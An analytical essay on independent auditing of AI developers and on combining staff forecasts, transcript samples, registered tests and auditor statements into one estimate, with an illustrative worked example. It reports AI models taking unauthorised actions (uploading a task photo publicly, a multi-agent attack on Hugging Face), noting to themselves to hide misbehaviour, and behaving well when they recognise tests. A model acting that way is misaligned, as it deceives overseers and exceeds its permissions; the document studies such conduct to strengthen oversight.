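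Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 plants with clean reports. A clean report should therefore have lowered an outsider's estimate of the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The improvement held when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, which suggests that the firms already knew how to measure accurately. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

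The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. This matters for AI because a developer could easily pay into a pool, but an auditor's judgment about a model is harder to repeat than a reading from a chimney.

### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

After OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR early access to their models, some people began to describe it as an auditor. METR replied that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect deployment. It also lacked the access for a proper evaluation, since OpenAI had not let it train GPT-4 further or test the final version. Refusing the title made it harder for the companies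 to present these informal pilots as oversight.

| METR's work | Developer's control over publication | What METR could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Complete | No findings |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Redactions and a general veto | That a review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, with four developers | Redactions, but no approval of the report | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
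| Embedded team at Anthropic from October 2026 | Redactions in narrow categories | Limits on access, and objections to redactions |

Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact in the February review. METR explained that it was still piloting the process and aimed to limit future publication reviews to redactions, which it achieved with the October agreement. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned about trade secrets, both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

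A veto does less damage if the public knows that a review has begun. If the developer blocks every unfavourable review by the auditor who endorses 95% of correct reassurances and 40% of wrong ones, an outsider who knows about a review and never sees it published should raise their estimate of the chance that the model is over the threshold from 6.3% to about 45%. Anthropic had let METR say throughout that it was reviewing the February report, so a veto would have been embarrassing. If the developer can try three such auditors in secret and publish the first endorsement, that endorsement should lower the outsider's estimate only to about 5%, even if the auditors' errors are independent.

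Companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* pilot could withdraw without public notice any time before they approved the use of their non-public information. This probably made it easier to recruit four competing developers for an untried exercise, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and then withdrew. A better contract would run for a fixed term and let the developer end access early only for a stated reason, such as a security breach, and the auditor could publish that reason. The auditor should also be free to list every document and interview that the developer refused.

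Contract terms don't remove every pressure on an auditor. The four companies in METR's pilot had no right to approve its report, but METR admits that its need for good working relationships with them affected its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but its account shows that an auditor can soften its language without being asked.

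Some developer control over publication is reasonable in less formal work. METR's Lucas Sato defended OpenAI's review of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 on the grounds that the report was not meant as formal oversight. He listed the redactions, which included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none had affected METR's conclusions. An outsider should expect anyone who signs an attestation to work under much stricter terms.

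### Liability for a false statement

An auditor who faces no penalty for being wrong has less reason to investigate carefully. In the United States, investors can sue an accountant who certifies false accounts in a company's share offering, unless the accountant can show that they investigated reasonably. A similar rule for AI auditors would reward careful work, but it would also encourage them to attest only to trivial claims, and it might drive out small nonprofits that could not afford insurance or a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise in which the law protects auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice.

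The developer should be liable too, because an auditor can seldom detect a well-hidden document. Financial auditors ask a company's managers to sign a letter confirming that they have handed over all relevant records. An AI developer's chief executive could sign a similar letter before each attestation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act already prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so shareholder lawsuits may be the larger deterrent. Kahn notes that developers that go public could face such suits if they had not hired auditors and something then went badly wrong.

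### Moving to the other side

Few people have both the technical and governance skills that AI auditing requires, and Kahn reports that developers often lure them away with lucrative job offers. An auditor who hopes for such an offer may avoid offending the developer, but may also try to impress it with rigorous work.

Research on credit-rating analysts supports both possibilities. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who joined a company they had rated tended to inflate its ratings before they moved. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their peers.

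Barring auditors from jobs at AI developers for a year or two would reduce the temptation to be lenient with a possible future employer. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they can take a job with a bank they oversaw. Miles Brundage and colleagues want such cooling-off periods to apply in both directions, since a former employee may still own shares or be reluctant to criticise old colleagues. But a long ban could exclude or deter many qualified auditors, because a large share of them have worked for a developer or might want to. Brundage himself spent seven years at OpenAI. A ban that covers only the companies a person has audited would deter fewer people, particularly if the auditing organisation pays part of their salary while they wait.

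### Inspectors who work on site

Clubic reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. Research on banks suggests that close supervision helps. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used records of how US supervisors spent their time. They found that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district received more attention than similar banks that happened to be in districts with bigger neighbours. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and grew no more slowly.

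The examiner's employer also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how federal and state examiners treated the same US banks under the same rules, using banks that alternate between the two on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and the paper found no sign that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. AI auditors could also be lenient for a sincere reason, such as believing that a particular developer is safer than its rivals.

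Inspectors who work alongside the people they inspect can lose their independence. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis and found that its examiners had become too deferential. One person told him they had seen this "capture" set in within three weeks. Resident examiners can also miss what a bank doesn't show them. About 65 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion on positions that the examiners had barely looked at.

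The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guards against capture by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years and forbidding them to own shares in the companies it regulates. Its rules also give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to regular employees' access, and forbid plants to announce that an inspector has arrived. Fees that plants pay to the government cover most of the commission's costs, but plants don't choose their inspectors.

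Even these protections failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had not caught it. The commission had also let the plant run six weeks past the date by which its own staff wanted an inspection. Its inspector general concluded that the commission had done so largely to spare the owner financial harm.

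Aviation shows the risk of having a company's own employees inspect its products. The Federal Aviation Administration let about 1,500 Boeing employees check parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found cases in which these employees had failed to pass important safety information to the agency. Boeing had also withheld information from the agency directly, so delegation alone did not cause the crashes. Congress kept the system but gave the agency the power to approve each employee who inspects on its behalf.

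### Where AI is different

Gujarat's auditors compared physical quantities, such as chimney emissions, with a legal limit. If two of them disagreed, a third measurement could show who had been lenient. Cotra points out that AI developers don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a model is close to replacing researchers.

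Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, so random assignment could prevent lasting ties between an auditor and a client. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and perhaps as few organisations can audit them. Assigning auditors at random would still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one, but the same auditors and developers would soon be paired again.

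Bank and nuclear inspectors have legal authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Rotating auditors also means losing more expertise in AI than at a reactor, because an auditor's knowledge of the models is hard to hand over. An auditing organisation could limit the loss by replacing only a third of its embedded team every six months.

### Laws and agreements in December 2026

The most prominent American commitment is a voluntary White House accord of September 29, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions. According to NPR, they also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord has no legal force, and CNBC notes that it is not yet settled who will fund the evaluators, how much access they will have and whom they will report to.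 A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultancy for a narrow review.

Illinois goes further with a law that requires developers to commission audits from 2028. A developer covered by the law can't stop having audits after a bad one, but it may still be able to change auditors. How well the law protects auditors' independence therefore depends largely on how strictly the state defines it. If developers keep releasing models at the pace of 2026, they will release many more before the requirement takes effect.

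California's registry of AI auditors addresses a different part of the problem. A registry can show outsiders who is in the business and give the state a way to collect complaints. But listing an auditor doesn't change who pays it, and outsiders might mistake the listing for an endorsement of its work.

The European Union has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine developers of such models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose systemic risks can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluations, and for free access for some outside evaluators. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to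 be safe, and developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. While qualified evaluators are scarce, developers may be able to use the second exemption often.

### Public, private and mixed auditors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares auditing in nine settings, including aviation, finance and medical software. Governments tended to be more involved where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, the information was sensitive, and a few firms dominated the market. Public bodies themselves judge the evidence on cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, for example, and collect some of it.

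Public auditors don't depend on developers for business and have the legal power to demand documents. Staff with security clearances can also examine dangerous material that a developer would withhold from a private firm. But governments hire slowly and pay much less than AI developers do. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. Davis-Besse also shows that a public regulator can go easy on a company without receiving money from it directly.

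Private auditors can recruit specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency can, which matters because a test may saturate within months. Several competing auditors are also more likely than a single agency to catch a problem, since they may not all have the same blind spot. But an auditor that wants a client to hire it again has a reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

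Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight would audit security and company governance, and run tests that need only prompts and responses. Brundage and colleagues would leave more of the auditing to private organisations, both for-profit and nonprofit. They want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of listed US companies. The nine cases don't show which division is best, because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing but did not measure how well it works.

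A system that combines public oversight with private auditors looks most promising for judgments based on insiders' experience. Auditors need months with a model and its developers, and private specialists can more easily spend that time, but the developer should not choose them. A public body could assign them from an accredited list, pay them from a levy on developers, and send a second team to repeat part of the work on one attestation in five. The second team should record its conclusion before reading the first team's. If the teams often disagree, outsiders will learn that the verdict depends heavily on who gives it, even when nobody can say which team is right.

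## Combining the four kinds of evidence on one claim

An outsider with a staff forecast, a sample of transcripts, a test result and an auditor's statement still has to combine them into one estimate. Suppose a developer claims that "in internal use over the next three months, this model will take a seriously unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions". This developer and its numbers are invented for illustration, but figures from real companies appear with their sources.

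### Fixing the terms

The three months run from January 1 to March 31, 2027. Staff expect to run about 2 million sessions, so the claim would hold if fewer than 200 of them had a serious case. An action counts as a serious case if the user's instructions or the company's rules forbid it and it changes, exposes or takes control of something outside the task.

Real incidents show how much the result depends on that definition. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes a model that uploaded a photograph from its task to a public website to run an image search. It also reports that in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, OpenAI found notes in which the model told itself to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. The definition in this example counts the upload as serious but not the notes. A developer that counted such notes too, and found them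 in 2.15% of sessions, would have a rate more than 200 times the limit.

The developer also needs to leave time to discover incidents, so it will settle the claim on April 30. OpenAI discovered one of its incidents ten days after it happened and another after about three weeks.

A low rate can still mean many incidents. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general as calling the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Eighty serious cases in 2 million sessions would be well within the limit, so the developer should publish the count next to the rate.

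### Four reassuring reports

**The staff forecast.** Forty people who use the model on most days each privately estimate the chance that the claim will prove false. The median is 4% and the mean is 9%, because three people answer 50%. From the group's record on earlier models, an outsider judges that a median this low would appear 90% of the time if the claim were true and 27% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio of false to true is 0.3. The forecast is the only report that takes future changes into account. Staff know, for example, that the company will give the model access to more systems in February.

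**The random sample.** The developer commits to its list of November sessions, draws 4,000 with a public random number, and finds no serious case. Suppose the rate of serious cases is about 4 in 10,000 if the claim is false and 1 in 50,000 if it is true, and the people reading the sessions notice 80% of them. A clean sample then has a 28% chance if the claim is false and a 94% chance if it is true, for a likelihood ratio of 0.3. The sample adds evidence of what the model did, including anything nobody noticed at the time. By itself, it is compatible with a rate as high as 9 in 10,000.

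That calculation treats sessions as independent, but they may not be when agents communicate. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counted as a session, one such episode would exceed the quarter's limit three times over, and a sample from a month without one would give little warning of it.

For the registered test, the developer writes 300 scenarios in which the easiest way to finish a task is to use a password or server that the instructions forbid. Under the registered rule, the model passes if it does this at most twice, and it does it once. Suppose a model over the limit would break the rules in 2% of these scenarios and a model under it in 0.3%. Their chances of passing would be 6% and 94%, a ratio of 0.06. But a deceptive model might behave well because it recognises the scenarios as a test, as Apollo Research (2026) warns. A one-in-four chance of this raises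 the ratio to about 0.3. The test adds evidence from 300 temptations that might take months to arise in ordinary work.

**The auditor's statement.** After six weeks on site, an auditor signs this statement: "In our opinion, the claim is correct. We watched the draw, reread 200 of the sampled sessions, checked the incident log and interviewed 12 of the forecasters. The developer withheld the records of one project. Our confidence is 85%." If the auditor would sign 90% of true claims and 27% of false ones, the ratio is again 0.3. The statement adds evidence from confidential records that readers of the other reports could not check.

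### Counting the same grounds several times

Suppose the outsider began with a 10% chance that the claim was false. Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 0.3^4\approx 0.0009,$$

or a chance of about 0.09%. This is correct only if the four reports are independent, given whether the claim is true.

Here they are not. Staff based their forecasts on the mishaps they remembered, and they wrote the test scenarios from the same memories. The auditor relied mainly on interviews with them. If the model misbehaves in a way that none of them has noticed, all three reports will look clean. Counting those three as one leaves two ratios:

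$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 0.3\times 0.3 = 0.01.$$

The chance is now about 1%, eleven times as high, although no report has changed.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the problem with a coin that could have any bias with equal probability. Two experts each see one flip land heads and report a two-thirds chance of heads next time. The right combined answer is still two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but three-quarters if they saw different flips. Their reports are identical in both cases, and *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that nobody can separate shared from private information by looking at the predictions alone.

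The outsider therefore needs to know what each report drew on. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) uses an "evidence matrix", a grid with a 1 wherever an expert saw a particular piece of evidence. A developer could publish one for its reports:

| Report (illustrative) | Staff memories of mishaps | November sessions | Staged scenarios | Confidential records |
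|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random sample | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Registered test | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Auditor's statement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The scenarios and the records do add something, so 1% is a cautious figure. For partial overlap, *Tell Me Why* (2025) derives a correction. If $t$ reports all overlap to the same degree $\rho$, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, one adds up the logarithms of their likelihood ratios and multiplies the sum by

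$$\frac{1}{1+(t-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the three overlapping reports count as much as one and a half independent ones, and the chance that the claim is false is about 0.5%. The formula assumes normally distributed evidence, and nobody can measure $\rho$ for a set of staff impressions. An honest summary would give a range of 0.1% to 1% and explain why the author favours one end.

Double counting can also occur when an auditor vouches for another report. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a case where this could happen, Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests. If Transluce finds the tests sound, outsiders should give more weight to the test results, but they should not count Transluce's finding as a separate result about the models.

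People readily make this mistake. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate a number from several computers' messages, some of which already incorporated the same signal. On a scale from 0 (full correction for the overlap) to 1 (no correction), the median was 0.68. With higher stakes, it was still 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero, though individuals still varied widely. This gives some reason to expect that a plain grid would help more than a warning.

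Developers may be especially slow to notice when favourable pieces of evidence overlap. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people signals about their performance on an IQ test, including signals that might be repeats. Participants generally underestimated how likely identical signals were to come from one source, especially when the signals were flattering. An outsider or a sceptical colleague should therefore fill in the grid.

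### What each procedure keeps and loses

The costs below are rough and illustrative. The auditor's assumes six people for four months at the rate implied by AVERI's budget.

| Procedure | Grounds it keeps | Grounds it loses | Cheapest way to game it | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forecast | How strongly daily use and hearsay have persuaded people | What they saw | Ask only the optimistic teams | 80 staff hours |
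| Random sample | What the model did in ordinary sessions | Work nobody gave the model, and what happened afterwards | Leave sessions off the list | 1,300 hours of reading, or less with AI help |
| Registered test | A hunch that someone can turn into a prediction | Surprises, and behaviour that stops when the model notices a test | Write easy scenarios | A month of engineering and $50,000 of computing |
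| Auditor's statement | Confidential records, and remarks made in passing | Nearly all the detail, for anyone but the auditor | Choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope | $0.9 million, plus the risk of leaks |

The forecast takes by far the fewest resources, and a developer could run one every month. The sample is the hardest to replace, because it is the only report in the example that would probably have had a different result if all the staff had missed the same thing.

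Keeping only the cheapest report would leave part of the claim without evidence, since the reports cover different parts of it. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, where each piece of evidence supports the whole claim even if another fails, from complementary ones, where each covers only a part. The November sample covers ordinary use before the new access in February, and the test covers rare temptations, so neither could replace the other if it failed.

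The distinction also applies to the plan in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests find no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it in internal use, and monitors would detect reasoning about it. If monitors could not detect such reasoning, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. Multiplying confidence in the last two claims as if they were independent would miss this connection.

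### An order of work

1. Bring in the auditor while the developer is still drafting the claim. An auditor who arrives later cannot tell which definitions the developer tried and dropped. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments OpenAI agreed in November checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, and watching these steps would be one way to do that.

2. Collect private forecasts before any discussion of the model, and before anyone sees the sample or the test. Once a manager has spoken or a result has circulated, 40 forecasts may contain little more than one opinion. The auditor should record a forecast on the same day.

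3. Register the test, along with the rules for reading transcripts and for handling conflicting results. At least a third of the scenarios should come from people who have not worked with this developer's staff, so that the test can fail where staff memories would not have predicted it.

4. Commit to the list of sessions, and only then draw the sample. The auditor should compare the list with the computing logs before the draw, because a missing block of sessions is easier to restore than to explain.

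5. Read the sample and run the test separately, with readers who have seen neither the forecasts nor the test results. Forensic laboratories have a similar practice called linear sequential unmasking, which NIST's *Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU)* defines as a procedure for the order in which experts examine documents, to minimise bias. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extend the idea to expert decisions in general, because people can reach different decisions from the same information in a different order.

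6. Let the auditor interview staff after forming a view from the transcripts and records. Company observers should stay out of the room. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, developers and evaluators have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work to prevent leaks, which would make a frank interview very unlikely.

7. Show staff all the results, collect a second round of forecasts, and publish both rounds with the grid of shared grounds.

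8. After April 30, sample the quarter itself and score everyone. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate stayed below 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,500 sessions without a case if readers still notice only 80%. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, note that the tools for reading transcripts on this scale need evaluating too, so the developer should plant some known cases among the sessions and report how many the tools find.

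A developer short of time could skip the second round of forecasts, but it could not undo the damage done by looking at results before registering the test or by drawing the sample before fixing the list.

### When the reports conflict

Suppose the sample and the test are clean but the forecasts are alarming, with a ratio of 3 instead of 0.3, and the auditor has not yet reported. Multiplying the three ratios lowers the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 2.9%, but that may be too low. If staff are worried because the model seems to recognise tests, they would expect a clean test even if the claim were false, so the result provides almost no reassurance. Leaving out the test gives a 9% chance that the claim is false.

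The developer therefore has to find out what the worried people saw before it can do the calculation. It should ask each of them to describe one thing they observed, through the auditor if they prefer, and check whether the test could have detected it. Sometimes the worries and the test concern different things. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Staff who had worked with an early version could be right to worry even if the test of the final version was correct.

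If the observation points to something the test missed, the developer should write new scenarios, register them, and search past sessions for similar cases. Meanwhile, it could withdraw the permission that worries staff, such as access to passwords, and let the model continue its other work. The developer should choose this default before the results arrive, because deadline pressure could influence the choice afterwards.

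Some worries will not lead to any observation. The developer should still publish how many people hold them and how those people have scored on past forecasts. If three people with good records share a worry, that is a reason to pay for a larger sample. The same may be true if their records are poor but they are the only people who work on the systems in question.

Staff should be able to report concerns without waiting for a survey. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, the company tracks, investigates and discloses individual cases. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says any employee can flag a case and ask for public disclosure, though technical staff decide whether to disclose it. Giving an auditor the list of refused requests would make this process more useful to outsiders.

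The evidence can also conflict the other way, with staff unworried but one serious case confirmed among the 4,000 sessions. Under the same assumptions as before, exactly one case is about six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so the sample alone raises the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 40%. If the forecasters didn't know about the case, their reassuring forecasts should not simply bring that figure back down. They should see the case and forecast again. If they then say that such things happen all the time and don't matter, the developer has learned that its staff disagree with its definition of "serious".

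An auditor's refusal to sign is harder to weigh because the reason may be in records that nobody else can read. If the auditor can't explain the refusal, outsiders should give it as much weight as they would have given a signature.

### Reporting the judgment that remains

Some of the developer's confidence will not fit into any of the four reports. Suppose the public evidence supports a 1% chance that the claim is false, but the developer's safety officer puts it at 0.3%. Moving from 1% to 0.3% takes a likelihood ratio of about 0.3. The officer's unexplained judgment is thus doing as much work as one of the full procedures, and the developer should disclose it in about this form:

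> The four procedures support an estimate of 1%. Our safety officer, who was not among the forecasters, estimates 0.3% after eight months with this model and its predecessors. She thinks the model's violations look careless rather than deliberate, but cannot fully explain how she tells the difference. Two of the five colleagues we asked disagree with her. We would make the same decision at 1%. We will ask her again after the model gains new access in February.

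It matters that the officer took no part in the forecast, because otherwise her impression would already be in the 1% and the developer would be counting it twice. The two dissenters show that experience with the model doesn't lead everyone to her view. The statement's sentence about the decision matters most, because a developer that could proceed only at 0.3% would be asking the public to rely on her word, and it should say so.

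The same statement should list the assumptions behind the numbers. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that many of these cannot currently be well justified. In this example, the 80% detection rate is one such assumption. If readers noticed only 20% of serious cases, the sample's likelihood ratio would rise from 0.3 to 0.74 and the final estimate from 1% to 2.4%. Publishing both estimates lets a sceptic choose an assumption without redoing the calculation.

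Real reports often omit even the inference from result to conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a commentary on publications by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. A developer that tries to write the explanation may find it has none beyond its staff's impression. The attempt is still useful, since Barrett and colleagues found that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case. For instance, the developer might discover in time that nobody has measured how many serious cases its readers miss.
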